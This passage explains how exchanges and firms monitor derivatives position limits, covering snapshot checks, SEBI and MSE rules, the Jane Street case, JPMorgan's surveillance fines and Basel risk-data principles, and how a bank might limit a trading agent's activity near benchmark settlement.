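Snapshots can miss a short-lived position. Suppose a trader exceeds the limit for 30 minutes in the middle of the day, and three snapshots are taken at independent random times between 09:15 and 14:45. The chance that at least one falls within those 30 minutes is about 25%. Because a provisional breach also requires the trader to be over the limit at a second check 15 minutes later, the chance of recording one is only about 13%. At the pace alleged in the Bank Nifty case, a trader could go from no position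 to the ₹5,000 crore limit in less than five minutes.

Snapshots work much better for positions that last all day. On 17 January 2024, Jane Street's companies together started the day short ₹7,311 crore, which is above the current net limit, and their position kept growing through the morning. Any snapshot that morning would have shown the excess, provided the exchange combined the companies' positions.

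When a trader exceeds the limits, exchanges must ask why and examine the trader's activity in the shares that make up the index. This review is similar to the check in a firm-wide penalty, but it happens after the trades.

On expiry days, a trader who commits a breach must also put down a deposit. According to a December 2025 circular from the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India, which applies the same framework, the deposit for an intraday breach is 1.5 times the normal amount and stays blocked for a month. Intraday breaches on other days require no deposit. Since the trader gets the money back, the penalty is mainly losing the use of it for that month. At an interest rate of 10% a year, this costs about ₹0.8 crore for each ₹100 crore deposited, which is small next to the profits SEBI alleges. Under the circular, anyone who takes large option positions is also expected to have their own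 system for calculating delta, so the trading firm has to do the continuous monitoring.

SEBI says its rules for commodity derivatives require exchanges to monitor open positions in real time rather than rely on snapshots. Another SEBI proposal would deliberately use older data. *Review of existing position limits for Trading Members in Equity Derivatives Segment*, from December 2025, would set each broker's limit for index options partly from the previous day's total of open contracts, measured by delta, so that brokers know their limit before trading begins. Clearing houses would supply option deltas during the day so that brokers could track their positions, but compliance would still depend on the position at the end of the day.

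Yesterday's market total is acceptable for a limit on size, because the total usually changes slowly and brokers benefit from a predictable number. A firm's exposure can reverse within minutes, so day-old data would be a poor choice for a manipulation penalty.

### Data that never arrives

The error bound assumes that every position reaches the system eventually, but a system can miss trading activity altogether, as JPMorgan's trade surveillance did. In March 2024, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined the bank a combined $348 million. The OCC found that it had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. In May, the CFTC ordered the bank's securities arm to pay another $200 million over similar gaps.

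These orders concern trade surveillance, but a position system can fail in the same way. If a venue's data never enters the system, no record looks old and no alert goes off. The recorded exposure may seem current even though it omits every contract from that venue. A worst-case charge doesn't help, because the firm calculates the range from the feeds it knows about.

To find such a gap, the firm has to compare its records with a source outside the feed. It can match the number of trades from each venue against the clearing house's count, or check that every account in the register has sent either a trade or a confirmation that it made none. Comparing two databases that receive the same feed would not reveal the gap, because both would lack the same trades. To test the whole route at once, the firm can also place a small test trade in each account and check that it appears in the group's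 total.

Large banks have long struggled with firm-wide data. In 2013 the Basel Committee published principles for aggregating banks' risk data. In a progress report of November 2023, it found that only two of 31 globally important banks fully complied, and that no principle was fully in place at all 31.

That is discouraging for anyone who wants a firm-wide exposure within six seconds, but the comparison is imperfect because the principles cover all of a bank's material risks, including its loans, whereas a trading agent's penalty needs only the contracts linked to prices the agent can move. A bank could start with one benchmark and the few desks that hold contracts on it, and measure how late and how complete their records are. It could then allow the agent to trade near that benchmark's settlement only when the remaining error is small enough.
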